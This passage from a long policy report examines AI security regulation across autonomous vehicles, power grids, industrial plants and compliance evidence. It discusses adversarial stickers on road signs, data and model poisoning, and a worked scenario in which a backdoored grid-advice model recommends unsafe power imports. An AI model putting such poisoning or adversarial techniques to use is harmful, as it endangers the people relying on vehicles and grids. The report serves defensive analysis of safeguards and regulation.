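Both road tests measured what the car displayed, not how it drove. A misread sign causes harm only if the error lasts long enough to enter the car's memory, the planning software acts on it, and neither another safeguard nor the driver corrects it in time.

*Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* (2023) compared several attacks on stop signs. The most effective one worked more than 70% of the time on average against the recognition model alone. In a complete driving system at ordinary speeds, none caused a stop-sign violation. *SoK* (2022) gives an explanation from similar simulations. The attacks worked well at close range, but by then the system had already recorded the sign and kept planning to stop. One attack succeeded at 10 mph but failed at 15 to 30 mph.

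A false sign can have more effect. In Ma and colleagues' simulation, their pattern made the car stop unnecessarily in all ten trials, because the car recognised it from far enough away to react. Older attacks, which worked only at short range, never made it stop.

Newer designs may also be easier to mislead. *ReasonBreak* (2026) tested two versions of Alpamayo, a driving model that reasons about a scene and plans the car's path. The model's driving decisions affected its next inputs, as they would on a road. Attacks changed the planned path in 72% of cases for the first version and 48% for the second. The reassuring results from 2022 and 2023 apply to systems with separate recognition, tracking and planning, so a carmaker shouldn't rely on them for a model that combines these tasks. The carmaker needs to test the complete vehicle and measure its speed, braking and position.

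### What ISO/PAS 8800 adds

Two older standards cover vehicle hazards that don't involve an attacker. ISO 26262 deals with faults, such as a broken camera, and ISO 21448 deals with systems that work as designed but not well enough, such as a camera that can't read signs in low sun. ISO/PAS 8800 adds guidance for AI. According to *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026), it recommends deriving the AI's safety requirements from sources that include the vehicle's safety requirements, the range of inputs the AI will face, and weaknesses discovered in use.

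For the sign reader, this means specifying the weather, lighting, countries and damaged signs it must handle, then collecting data and setting tests to match. Of the standards they compared, Pavlitska and colleagues consider ISO/PAS 8800, which covers robustness, the most comprehensive on risks specific to machine learning. The company could use the same set of altered signs for both its safety and security tests.

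But ISO/PAS 8800 doesn't specify how often the camera may be wrong. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) points out that the standard assumes someone has already translated the acceptable risk for the whole vehicle into targets for the AI component. Setting those targets is difficult because the same misread sign can be harmless on an empty road and deadly outside a school.

### The gap left by the AI Act

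Unlike the scan software, vehicles are directly subject to only a few of the AI Act's provisions. When the Commission writes detailed rules on safety-related AI under EU vehicle law, it must take the Act's requirements for high-risk systems into account. Carmakers will have to meet only what vehicle law requires, not Article 15 directly, even though ERTICO, a European partnership for intelligent transport, lists vehicle safety components among the products whose high-risk duties begin in August 2028. By contrast, software that manages road traffic from a control centre can fall directly under the Act from December 2027.

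Until vehicle law contains such requirements, R155 is the main binding security rule for the camera. Its threat list only partly covers attacks on AI.

| Attack | Closest threat in Annex 5 | What the annex leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | Staff abusing their access to servers | Whether the servers include those that hold training data |
| Model poisoning | A supplied part built to enable an attack | How to test a model for a backdoor |
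| Adversarial example | Manipulating the information a sensor collects | Attacks that change the road and not the car |
| Model theft | Extracting proprietary software | Copying a model through its outputs |

The entry on sensors shows the problem most clearly. Its example is a magnet held against a gearbox sensor, and its mitigation is to prevent and detect unauthorised access, which does not address a sticker on a public sign. The duty to consider "any other relevant risk" should cover the sticker, but a manufacturer could argue that R155 concerns threats to electronic components and that a misleading sign is an ordinary safety problem. The authority should reject that argument because the person who places the sticker is deliberately manipulating a vehicle function.

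Authorities may not be well prepared to judge the evidence. According to a proposal for a UN working group, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *AI*, they lacked a frame of reference for auditing how manufacturers develop AI. The group now exists and has until June 2027 to submit a formal document (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026). Fully driverless vehicles will also need a safety management system and a safety case under a regulation adopted in June, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The regulation gives authorities another opportunity to ask about altered signs, but it doesn't cover ordinary cars with driver assistance.

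### Language models in transport

*I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (2026) concludes that the methods in ISO/PAS 8800 are incomplete for language models in vehicles. A September 2026 review suggests that researchers who apply these models to transport rarely consider security.

In *On the security and privacy of LLMs in Mobility*, Conti, Perinello and Salviati (2026) searched a scientific database, found 125 publications and reviewed the 35 left after removing duplicates, reviews and irrelevant work. They scored each paper on eight criteria drawn from the AI Act. A score of 1 means the paper doesn't mention the subject, 3 means it includes a one-off assessment, and 5 means the work is fully integrated into development.

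| Criterion | Average score |
|---|---|
| Defined accuracy measures | 3.03 |
| Robustness and resistance to attack | 1.57 |
| Cybersecurity protection | 1.17 |
| Adversarial testing | 1.11 |
| Attack tests of the whole system | 1.09 |
| Measures to reduce risk | 1.06 |
| Marking of AI-generated content | 1.03 |
| Summary of training data | 1.00 |

Only two of the 35 papers put any security measure into practice. The gap in scores between accuracy and the other criteria is too large to be explained by chance in the scoring, but the review doesn't show that products on the road are insecure. Most of the papers describe research on predicting or managing traffic, not software inside cars, and a low score may mean only that a paper didn't report something. Three of the criteria come from the Act's duties for providers of the most powerful general-purpose models, so applying them to a university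 team that uses someone else's model is unfair. Conti and colleagues don't report how many people did the scoring or how often they agreed, and they use the AI Act's old deadlines.

### Should other sectors approve the organisation too?

Approving only a product works badly when the product and the attacks on it keep changing. The certificate for the carmaker's management system covers work that continues after the sale, such as detecting new sticker attacks and sending out fixes. The authority can also withdraw the certificate, a powerful sanction because it can endanger the approval of every model that depends on it. The separate vehicle check matters just as much, since a company with excellent procedures can still make a car whose camera is easy to fool.

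Many medical device makers already undergo a similar assessment, in which notified bodies examine their quality management systems. R155 is more unusual in requiring authorities to share their assessment methods and allowing them to comment on each other's, which makes it harder for a manufacturer to seek out a lenient authority. Other sectors could copy this with little effort.

Recent proposals to amend R155, listed by GlobalAutoRegs (2026), also show weaknesses in the model. Five countries, including France and Germany, want the same authority to issue the company certificate and the vehicle approval, so that one body sees both. An earlier British paper noted that this would have major consequences for manufacturers that use several authorities. Another British paper warned that R155 covers risks from suppliers but not from the companies that operate automated vehicles. Someone who hacked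 an operator's control room could send false commands to a car. Germany has asked what happens to safety duties if the manufacturer goes out of business, since nobody would be left to run the certified processes.

On balance, the two-part model would suit other providers that sell several high-risk products and update them often. The emergency-dispatch company, which currently assesses itself, is a reasonable candidate because its model changes every six months and its mistakes can kill people. For a small company with one product that rarely changes, a separate certificate would probably add more paperwork than security, and a thorough assessment of the product and how it is updated would be enough. Either way, the assessors need to attack the AI themselves or watch someone else attack it.

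## How are security and regulation combined in power grids and industrial plants?

Power grids and industrial plants keep AI systems away from the controls and enforce safety limits the AI can't change, so a compromised system can do less harm. North American utilities must also follow binding security standards, but these have no rules specific to AI. In the EU, the AI Act covers AI that acts as a safety component in the electricity supply, while AI in factory machines has followed a separate regulatory route since July 2026.

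### Why safety and availability come first

Operational technology (OT) means the computers and devices that monitor or control physical equipment, such as pumps, turbines and circuit breakers. An office that finds an intruder can disconnect the affected computers, and staff lose a day's work. If a chemical plant disconnects the computer that cools a reactor, the reactor may overheat. Plants therefore usually rank safety and availability above secrecy. A saboteur who falsifies a turbine's temperature reading could destroy the turbine, which would do more harm than a spy seeing the reading.

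CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), joint guidance from US agencies and partners in six other countries, gives priority to keeping network diagrams and descriptions of control logic secret. These stay useful to attackers for years. A pressure reading normally loses its value quickly, but a model trained on such readings may retain traces of them for much longer.

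Industrial equipment can last for decades. Many controllers can't run modern security software, and a plant may be able to patch them only during a planned shutdown. Engineers often have to protect these controllers by limiting what can reach them.

### Zones and conduits

Under IEC 62443, an international series of standards for industrial security, a plant's owner divides the equipment into zones, which are groups with similar security needs. Controlled connections called conduits link the zones. The owner works out what an attacker could do in each zone and gives it a target security level, from 1 for accidental or casual misuse to 4 for skilled, highly motivated attackers with large resources.

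A water company might put its chlorine pumps in one zone and its offices in another. If office staff need the daily chlorine figures, the conduit between the zones can carry figures out of the pump zone and let nothing in. A criminal who steals an office password then can't use it to reach the pumps.

Many operators lack even this basic separation. *Cyber experts call on CISA to create mandatory federal OT rules* (Greig, 2026) describes attacks on hundreds of water systems in at least 12 US states. Much of the affected equipment should not have been on the internet, had default passwords or none, and shared a network with other systems.

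Zones help less against a model that was poisoned before the plant installed it. A security level describes how well a zone resists intruders, so a backdoored model can run in a level 4 zone without anyone having broken in.

### What CISA and its partners recommend

The joint guidance from CISA and its partners is voluntary. It advises owners to check first whether an established, simpler tool would do the job, to test AI away from live equipment, to log its inputs and outputs, and to set thresholds at which the plant returns to control without AI. It says contracts should require suppliers to disclose where their products use AI and to let the owner turn it off. It concludes that large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology.

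They want operators to compare false alarms with the number of real faults. Suppose a generator fails about once in 1,000 days, and a model that predicts failures raises a false alarm on 1% of days. Operators will see about ten false alarms for every real failure. An attacker who could trigger a few more false alarms might lead them to ignore the model altogether.

CISA and its partners acknowledge that current AI standards mostly suit office IT, and they appear not to have revised the guidance in 2026. A newer CISA alert, *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026), reports numerous US incidents, some at critical infrastructure organisations, in which attackers used AI agents to automate parts of an intrusion. The agents work faster and on a larger scale but exploit the same weaknesses as before, so the water companies' missing passwords matter even more.

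### The binding rules for North American grids

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes the Critical Infrastructure Protection (CIP) standards, and in the United States the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approves them. The standards sort grid computer systems into high, medium and low impact categories. Like Article 15 of the AI Act, they set required results and let the utility choose the technology.

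In March 2026, FERC (2026) approved revised versions of 11 standards, which should apply from July 2028. Their subjects include staff access, network perimeters, recovery plans, configuration changes and suppliers. Most of these standards would affect an AI tool in a control centre, but they do not fit it exactly. For example, a utility that tracks software versions to detect changes might miss a retrained model that runs inside the same version. Certrec's *Most Significant NERC CIP Updates for 2026* lists another standard, which has protected real-time data sent between control centres since July 2026. This makes it harder to falsify measurements on their way to a model.

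The standards neither encourage nor forbid AI, as Energy Central points out. *CIP Roadmap* (Buchanan, 2026) reports that attacks on AI tools came 18th when NERC asked the industry to rank 21 emerging risks. This ranking is weak evidence that the risk is small, since NERC received only 88 responses and 43 of them indicated fatigue with the number of risks. None of the recommendations Buchanan presents is specific to AI.

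Most grid computer systems are in the low-impact tier, which has the fewest requirements. FERC's *Order No. 918; Critical Infrastructure Protection Reliability Standard CIP-003-11* (2026) adds requirements for these systems to authenticate remote users, protect login details in transit and detect malicious traffic. Two individual commenters objected that this wasn't enough. Tammer Haddad argued that detection without a required response lets intruders stay, and Michael Ravnitzky wanted utilities to separate their networks or take equivalent measures. FERC approved the standard unchanged, pointing out that utilities already need incident response plans for these systems and that NERC was working on better guidance.

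The objectors' concern applies especially to AI, because one supplier's model can run at many small sites. If 200 solar farms of 20 megawatts (MW) each used the same compromised model, an attacker could disturb 4,000 MW of generation without accessing any high-impact system.

### What a safety limit is worth

A fifth imaginary company sells software that recommends changes to how power flows across a grid. *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), a white paper from the Texas grid operator ERCOT, describes similar real-time recommendations for control-room staff.

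One of the company's customers supplies a city that uses 1,000 megawatts (MW). Local power stations could produce all of it, but imported power is €40 per megawatt-hour (MWh) cheaper. Two lines bring in the imported power, and each can carry 500 MW. The city normally imports 500 MW, split evenly between the lines, so if one fails the other can carry the full amount. The grid must survive the loss of any one component, which grid operators call the N-1 rule.

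An attacker poisons the model so that it recommends importing 900 MW during storms. The advice looks sensible because each of the two lines would carry 450 MW, below its maximum, and the city would save €16,000 an hour. Then lightning disables one line, the other has to carry all 900 MW, and protective equipment disconnects it.

The grid operator has four safeguards, all of which follow the joint guidance:

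1. **One-way data transfer.** The control network sends measurements to the AI's computer over a link that can't carry anything back. An attacker who takes over the model can't use it to send commands or break into the control network, but the model can still give bad advice.
2. **Operator approval.** The advice appears on a separate screen, and a person enters any change by hand. This should stop absurd recommendations. A plausible one may get through, particularly if the previous 5,000 were good.
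3. **A fixed limit.** The control system rejects any command that would raise imports above 500 MW, whoever enters it.
4. **Manual fallback.** Staff can switch the tool off and follow a standard schedule.

The table shows what happens if the operator approves the bad advice. It assumes a blackout lasts six hours and costs society €10,000 for each MWh not supplied.

| | Without the limit | With the limit |
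|---|---|---|
| Imports during the storm | 900 MW | 500 MW |
| Load on the second line after the first fails | 900 MW, so it disconnects | 500 MW, its maximum |
| Supply lost | 900 MW | None |
| Energy not supplied | 5,400 MWh | None |
| Cost of the blackout | €54 million | None |
| Supply lost if the storm disables both lines | 900 MW | 500 MW |

With the limit in place, the attacker can still waste money. The worst advice the poisoned model could give is to import nothing, which would cost an extra €20,000 an hour. If nobody noticed for a day, the bill would be €480,000, less than 1% of the cost of the blackout. The grid operator can make this estimate without knowing how the attacker poisoned the model or whether anyone can detect the poisoning.

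The limit has to apply to total imports, not to the size of each change, or ten steps of 40 MW would take the city from 500 to 900 MW. It also has to be lowered when one line is out for maintenance. Changing it should take two engineers working inside the control network, using line measurements that the AI system can't alter. If the attacker can falsify those measurements too, the limit may fail along with the model.

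In this example, if the standard schedule imports 400 MW, running without the tool costs only €4,000 an hour, so staff can afford to switch it off on suspicion alone. Losing more of the automation would be much harder to manage. The IT Nerd's *New report urges stronger OT security as AI-powered attacks threaten critical infrastructure* (2026) cites a SANS Institute survey in which only 15% of respondents said their organisations could fully sustain manual operations beyond 48 hours. CISA and its partners warn that reliance on AI can erode manual skills, so the grid operator should regularly run a shift without the tool.

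### Is the tool high-risk under the AI Act?

The AI Act's listed areas include safety components in the supply of electricity, water, gas and heating. The July 2026 amendments, reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), narrowed the term "safety component". It no longer covers AI used only for non-safety aspects of performance optimisation, unless the AI's failure would endanger health and safety.

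The company could argue that its software only saves money. That argument is weak without the import limit, because a failure could black out hospitals and traffic lights. The limit makes the argument much stronger, but the limit belongs to the customer, and the company can't assume that every customer has one. The company should treat the software as high-risk unless it can show that the software won't run without a working limit.

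### Who gets to see the evidence?

The public EU database of high-risk systems leaves out critical infrastructure. Providers register these systems nationally under Article 49, and the Act doesn't require countries to publish the entries. A public list showing which grid uses which model would help attackers choose targets. But without one, a researcher who discovers a backdoor in a model can't look up which grids depend on it, and may have to contact authorities in 27 countries. Authorities could make this easier by publishing the number of systems in each sector and passing warnings on to the operators concerned.

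NERC's rules protect BES (bulk electric system) Cyber System Information, which is non-public information, such as network layouts or security procedures, that could help someone attack a grid computer system. Mejia's *Grid Transformation* names two standards that apply when a utility stores this information in the cloud. Together, they require utilities to identify the information, protect it and control who can access it. A report showing which false measurements fool the power-flow model could well qualify, in which case the utility would have to authorise any outside tester before sharing it.

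Cloud-based AI makes this harder. The rules have allowed protected information in the cloud since January 2024, but according to Energy Central's *The power industry needs a new path to the cloud*, most utilities hesitate because they lack solid guidance on how to prove compliance. Morgan Lewis' *Rethinking CIP Compliance for Cloud and Emerging Technologies* (2026) explains that NERC is considering a parallel set of standards for cloud and other third-party systems.

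Auditors see the protected material, but the public gets only a summary. FERC (2025) reported, without naming any utilities, that most of the cybersecurity processes it audited that year met the mandatory requirements, although potential violations and security risks remained. Under the revised standards, a utility whose old equipment can't meet a requirement can choose an equally effective alternative without prior approval. FERC insisted that utilities report when they do this, but NERC's annual report to FERC will also be anonymised and contain only totals.

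This secrecy is reasonable while a weakness is unfixed, but customers can't tell whether their utility failed, and researchers can't check whether auditors examine AI at all. FERC could publish how many of the audited utilities use AI in control rooms and how many had tested it against attack, since neither figure would help an attacker much.

### Why machinery left the AI Act's main route

Suppose a factory robot has a camera that stops its arm when a worker comes close. Under the original AI Act, the high-risk duties would have applied to it directly, alongside the EU's Machinery Regulation. The July 2026 amendments replaced them with AI requirements that the Commission must add to the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* reproduces the text, under which the new requirements must reflect these parts of the Act:

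- the requirements for high-risk systems in Articles 8 to 15, including resistance to attack
- quality management (Article 17) and the keeping of logs (Article 19)
- monitoring after sale (Article 72) and reporting of serious incidents (Article 73).

The list leaves out Article 25, which requires a written agreement between a provider and its suppliers. Unless the Commission fills that gap, the robot maker may have no AI-specific right to information about a pre-trained vision model it buys. The list also leaves out the duties of deployers, in this case the factory.

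The European Union justified the move by citing the specific nature of the sector and the possible overlap between the two laws. A single law would let the manufacturer prepare one file for assessors who know how machines injure people. The Machinery Regulation already requires control systems to withstand reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts to create a hazard.

The preamble to the same amendments weakens the overlap argument, because it describes the AI Act as complementing product law "without duplicating" it. Two sets of procedures can still be a burden even if their requirements differ, but the Act already let manufacturers combine their risk and quality files. Separate rules may also diverge, so that the same vision model could be subject to different security tests in a factory robot and a surgical robot.

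The bigger risk is timing, because the protection that *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* describes as relocated, not dropped, will not be in place until the Commission has written the new requirements. Parliament or the Council can block them within two months, a period they can extend by another two. If the requirements are late, the AI Act's high-risk duties will not apply in their place.

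The sectoral route could work as well as the original one if the new text names data poisoning, adversarial examples and the other attacks in Article 15. Until that text exists, the robot maker can build to Article 15, because the amendments let it use the AI Act's harmonised standards to show compliance with the new machinery requirements once the Commission has cited those standards. It should also fit a light curtain that cuts power to the arm when someone steps through, regardless of what the camera detects.

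## Does complying with the rules make AI systems more secure?

Nobody has yet shown that complying with AI rules reduces successful attacks. The AI Act's main security duties don't apply until December 2027, so the best evidence comes from older rules on payment cards, data breaches and basic IT security. Studies of those rules that measured actual harm found reductions of about 10% or less, and some found none.

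The question combines three claims: that rules increase spending and paperwork, that they lead to better controls, and that they reduce successful attacks. Any of these can be true without the next. The scan company could spend €100,000 on documents and leave its model unchanged. It could also build a better filter against poisoned images, and attackers could switch to stolen passwords.

### What compliance costs

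The first claim is the easiest to support. Of the 87 requirements that Schnitzer and colleagues counted in the AI Act, 60 mainly concern processes or documents. Rules also make companies seek certificates. Cyber Essentials is a British government scheme that certifies five basic controls, including firewalls and prompt software updates. The *Cyber Essentials impact evaluation* (2024), commissioned by the UK's technology ministry, DSIT, surveyed 606 organisations that held or had held a certificate. Their main reason for first getting one was most often that government contracts required it (35%).

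The Commission's 2021 impact assessment for the AI Act estimated that meeting the requirements would cost €6,000 to €7,000 for an average high-risk system priced at €170,000, plus €3,000 to €7,500 for verification. The supporting study put the cost at up to 17% of the system's price, or about €29,000, for a company that wasn't already doing any of the required work. A company without a quality management system would pay another €193,000 to €330,000 to set one up and about €71,400 a year to maintain it. All these figures are forecasts based on a draft of the law.

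The cost of the quality system matters most for small companies. A company with ten products could spread the €193,000 across them at €19,300 each, while a company with one product would pay more for the quality system than for the product. The Act lets small companies scale the system down, and automated checks like Paul and Nandy's can reduce some of the other costs.

### Do companies end up with better controls?

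The payment card industry shows how a demanding standard can fail in practice. Shops that handle card data must follow a security standard from a council set up by Visa, Mastercard and other card companies. Most online shops show compliance by completing a questionnaire and passing a remote scan every three months.

Rahaman, Wang and Yao (2020), in *Security Certification in Payment Card Industry*, tested the scans by building an imitation shop with 35 weaknesses, 29 of which a remote scan should cover. They bought scans from six services for $250 to $2,995 a year. All six certified the shop while it still had major weaknesses, such as sending sensitive information unencrypted. None of the approved services detected SQL injection, in which an attacker sends commands to a shop's database through a web form. The researchers then checked 1,203 real shops and found that 86% had at least one violation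 that should have made them fail.

The study doesn't compare these shops with similar ones outside the scheme, so the rules may still have made them safer. But it shows that a certificate can be poor evidence of security. Shops buy their own scans, and a scanning service that fails many customers may lose them to a more lenient one. Not all providers under the AI Act need a notified body, but those that do likewise choose and pay their own.

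Cyber Essentials users were more positive. In the survey, 76% said they had taken precautions beyond the five controls. But users also thought they would very likely have adopted the controls without the scheme. Organisations that had never held a certificate were similarly confident about their security, so confidence is a poor measure of the scheme's effect.

How a company implements a control may matter more than whether it has one. *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy* (2024) reviewed 18 studies of real organisations. In one, requiring a second proof of identity at login reduced the risk of account takeover by 99%. In another, which compared 11 controls across whole organisations, the same measure had the weakest association with fewer insurance claims. This may be because companies leave some accounts unprotected.

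The review concludes that requiring specific controls is unlikely to reduce risk. This seems too strong, since the control works well on the accounts that have it. A better conclusion is that rules should require evidence of coverage and testing. For the scan company, an assessor should ask whether it has a poisoning filter and what share of training images passes through it.

### Do rules reduce successful attacks?

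The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported the most impressive figure, that organisations certified under Cyber Essentials were 92% less likely to make a cyber insurance claim. The figure comes from the provider of the free insurance included with certification. An earlier figure, based on 2022 claims, was 80%.

The problem with both is selection, because careful organisations may be likelier to get certified. Suppose careful organisations have a 1% chance of making a claim each year and careless ones 10%, and that certification has no effect at all. If 90% of certified organisations are careful but only 10% of the others are, the claim rates are

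certified: 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 10% = 1.9%

uncertified: 0.1 × 1% + 0.9 × 10% = 9.1%

Under these assumptions, certified organisations would make 79% fewer claims even if the certificate did nothing. The assumptions are extreme, so selection probably doesn't explain the whole difference. But certified organisations are unusual. The Record reported that in early 2024 they made up fewer than 1% of those eligible. The review of 18 studies shows the same problem among ransomware victims, where 69% of organisations that used a second proof of identity paid the ransom, compared with 81% of those that didn't. An extra login step doesn't help restore encrypted files, so the organisations that used it were probably better prepared in other ways.

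Some technical evidence suggests that the five controls can work. *Basic Cyber Hygiene*, by Such, Ciholas and colleagues, examined the networks of four small companies and a random sample of 200 known software vulnerabilities. Of the 137 that affected at least one company, the controls would fully protect against 69% and partly against another 29%. These figures assume almost perfect implementation, and real attackers don't choose vulnerabilities at random.

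Laws that make companies disclose data breaches provide better evidence about harm because American states adopted them at different times, so researchers can compare states that had a law with states that didn't yet have one. *Do data breach disclosure laws reduce identity theft?* (Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti, 2011) used complaints to the Federal Trade Commission from 2002 to 2009 and found that the laws reduced identity theft caused by breaches by 6.1%. A 2008 draft, which Schneier discussed at the time in *State Data Breach Notification Laws*, had put the effect at about 2%.

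The effect of a breach notification law seems to depend on what it requires. Kesari (2024), in *Do Data Breach Notification Laws Work?*, compared each state with a weighted mix of other states. Basic disclosure rules reduced reports of identity theft by about 3–5%, while requiring companies to notify state regulators reduced them by about 10%. Laws that also required disclosure of low-risk breaches increased reports by about 5%. People who receive a warning may check their accounts and report fraud they would otherwise have missed, so that increase might not mean more theft.

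*Do US State Breach Notification Laws Decrease Firm Data Breaches?* (2023) found no reduction in the number or size of breaches, or in later misuse of the data. The result on breaches is hard to interpret because, as Romanosky and colleagues had warned, disclosure laws reveal hidden breaches, so the recorded number can rise while the true number falls. The result on misuse is less affected by this problem and conflicts more directly with the studies that found a benefit.

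Legislators hoped that companies would improve security for fear of losing customers. Hydari, Liang and Telang (2024), in *Sound and Fury, Signifying Nothing*, tested whether customers leave after a breach, using the 2014 theft of 56 million card numbers from the American retailer Home Depot. They compared 188 stores that had a competing Lowe's store within three miles with 114 that didn't, reasoning that angry customers could switch only if they had an alternative nearby. Over 20 weeks of sales data, they found no evidence of lost sales. But the estimate is imprecise enough to be compatible with a fall of up to about 16%, and the data covered only debit card payments processed by one bank. The study gives a reason to doubt that publicity alone will make companies improve security, but it doesn't rule that out.

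These studies offer modest support for reporting AI incidents to an authority that can act on them. However, identity theft is very different from data poisoning, and none of the studies tested a rule about AI.

### Can an online tool tell a company whether it complies?

Many small companies will start with a free online compliance checker. In *An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers*, Tao, Kahraman and colleagues (2026) examined 12 of these tools, including one from the European Commission. Eight were questionnaires, two were chatbots, and two analysed documents or test results. The researchers wrote six test cases, including banned emotion recognition at work, high-risk recruitment software and a minimal-risk spam filter. They entered each case into the eight questionnaires and analysed the 48 resulting reports. They also checked which parts of the Act each of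 the 12 tools covered.

| Subject | Questionnaires that cover it (of 8) | Other tools that cover it (of 4) |
|---|---|---|
| Banned uses (Article 5) | 8 | 2 |
| Whether a system is high-risk (Article 6) | 8 | 2 |
| Risk management (Article 9) | 1 | 4 |
| Logging (Article 12) | 1 | 3 |
| Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity (Article 15) | 0 | 4 |

Tao and colleagues describe individual mistakes the tools made, but they don't report how often the tools agreed or erred overall, and they did not establish a legally correct answer for every output. One questionnaire treated all real-time biometric identification as banned, although the ban concerns its use for law enforcement in public places. A chatbot running on an older language model wrongly classified a system as banned, but the same chatbot running on a newer model correctly classified it as high-risk. In another conversation, a checker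 changed its answer from "prohibited" to "high-risk" after the user objected. The user was right, but objecting might also produce a wrong answer that suits the user. None of the 12 tools visibly checked whether a user's answers were complete and consistent.

The reports were also vague. On average, 65% of their sentences contained a word or phrase expressing uncertainty. Of 220 sentences with words such as "must" or "should", 168 included no practical step for the user to take. That measure is rather harsh, because a correct statement of a legal duty is useful in itself. If such statements count as actionable, the share that fails drops from 76% to 15%.

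Suppose the credit-scoring company fills in one of the questionnaires and learns that its product is high-risk. That is useful, but the company still knows nothing about how to resist poisoning. It should save its answers with the tool's name and the date, check that the tool reflects the July 2026 amendments, and then start on its threat model. If the result is "not high-risk", the company should ask a lawyer to confirm it, because a mistake could lead the company to never start the security work.

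### Four objections to security rules

Critics worry that rules encourage companies to meet requirements on paper without improving security. The payment-card study supports them, and so does the 2013 breach at the American retailer Target, which lost data on 40 million cards despite being marked as compliant. The best reply is that a minimum standard helps companies that would otherwise do even less. Even a very short checklist would have helped the American water systems with default passwords. Organisations with a more elaborate certificate can also miss the basics. In the British survey, 42% of 53 organisations certified to ISO 27001, an international security management standard, but not to Cyber Essentials said they met only some of the five basic controls.

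Liability makes it riskier for a company to do only what a compliance checklist requires. New EU product liability rules, which apply from 9 December 2026, explicitly cover software. If an injured person shows that a product failed to meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of harm they suffered, the court must presume the product was defective. A company therefore has a financial reason to make sure its controls work, although its lawyers may advise it to write down less about known weaknesses.

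Standards also lag behind attacks, and the AI Act's own standards are already late. Legislators partly addressed this problem by requiring results in Article 15 instead of listing defences. The British scheme reviews its technical controls every year, which suits fast-changing attacks better than waiting for a new edition of a European standard. AI standards could do the same, with a stable core and a list of test attacks that experts update every year.

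Critics also say that industry has too much influence over the standards. In 2025 the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory reported that companies and consultancies supplied more than half the members of the European committee drafting the AI standards. These firms have an interest in requirements that their products already meet, but they also employ many of the people who know how attacks work, and the Commission decides whether to cite a finished standard. The payment-card case suggests that weak checking can do as much damage as a weak standard, because the card companies' council set demanding rules that the scanning services failed to enforce. Public access to drafts and funding for independent experts would help limit industry's influence. Unannounced tests of assessors with a deliberately flawed system, like the imitation shop, would help reduce weak checking.

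Finally, compliance can be too expensive for small companies. Even Cyber Essentials, which many users consider affordable, had certified 31% of large British businesses but only 0.2% of those with fewer than ten staff. Fixed costs also favour large AI companies, which could leave customers with fewer suppliers. On the other hand, a recognised certificate gives buyers and sellers common terms for describing security. In the survey, 76% of users said that certification reduced the work of answering customers' security checks. Small suppliers that would otherwise have to answer a different questionnaire for every bank or hospital benefit most, but only if those customers accept the certificate instead.

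### What data could settle the question?

To test whether rules reduce successful attacks, researchers need to know which systems comply, which ones attackers compromise, and how many are in use. Governments often hold only part of this information. In December 2025 a British minister told Parliament that the government knew which organisations had Cyber Essentials certification but not whether they had reported an incident (Narayan, *Cybercrime*, 2025). Linking certification records to incident reports would be a cheap first step. The government's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (DSIT, 2026) already asks organisations about their security practices and the attacks they experienced, and could follow the same organisations before and after certification.

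Insurers could compare claims from companies that chose to certify with claims from companies whose customers required it. The second group should contain fewer unusually careful companies, so a similar drop in claims in both groups would be stronger evidence that certification works. Insurers would also need to record whether an attack involved an AI model, because a stolen password and a poisoned model can lead to the same claim.

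Incident reports under the AI Act will provide limited evidence of whether compliance improves security, even if there are many of them. Better logging reveals attacks that companies would previously have missed, so reports could rise as security improves. The duties also start on the same day in all EU countries, so researchers cannot compare countries as they compared American states. They could instead compare AI systems in the listed sensitive areas, where the duties begin in December 2027, with those in regulated products, where the duties begin eight months later, but that is a short period for observing rare attacks.

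Controlled attacks would give a clearer answer. Suppose compliance cuts the annual rate of successful attacks from 2% to 1%. Researchers would need about 2,300 systems in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level. If authorities instead hired testers to attack the systems, and compliance cut the share they broke from 40% to 20%, about 80 systems in each group would be enough. The testers should not know which systems comply. Authorities could also choose at random which providers to inspect first, then have the testers attack both the inspected systems and those awaiting inspection. This would remove the selection problem and show whether inspections make systems harder to break.
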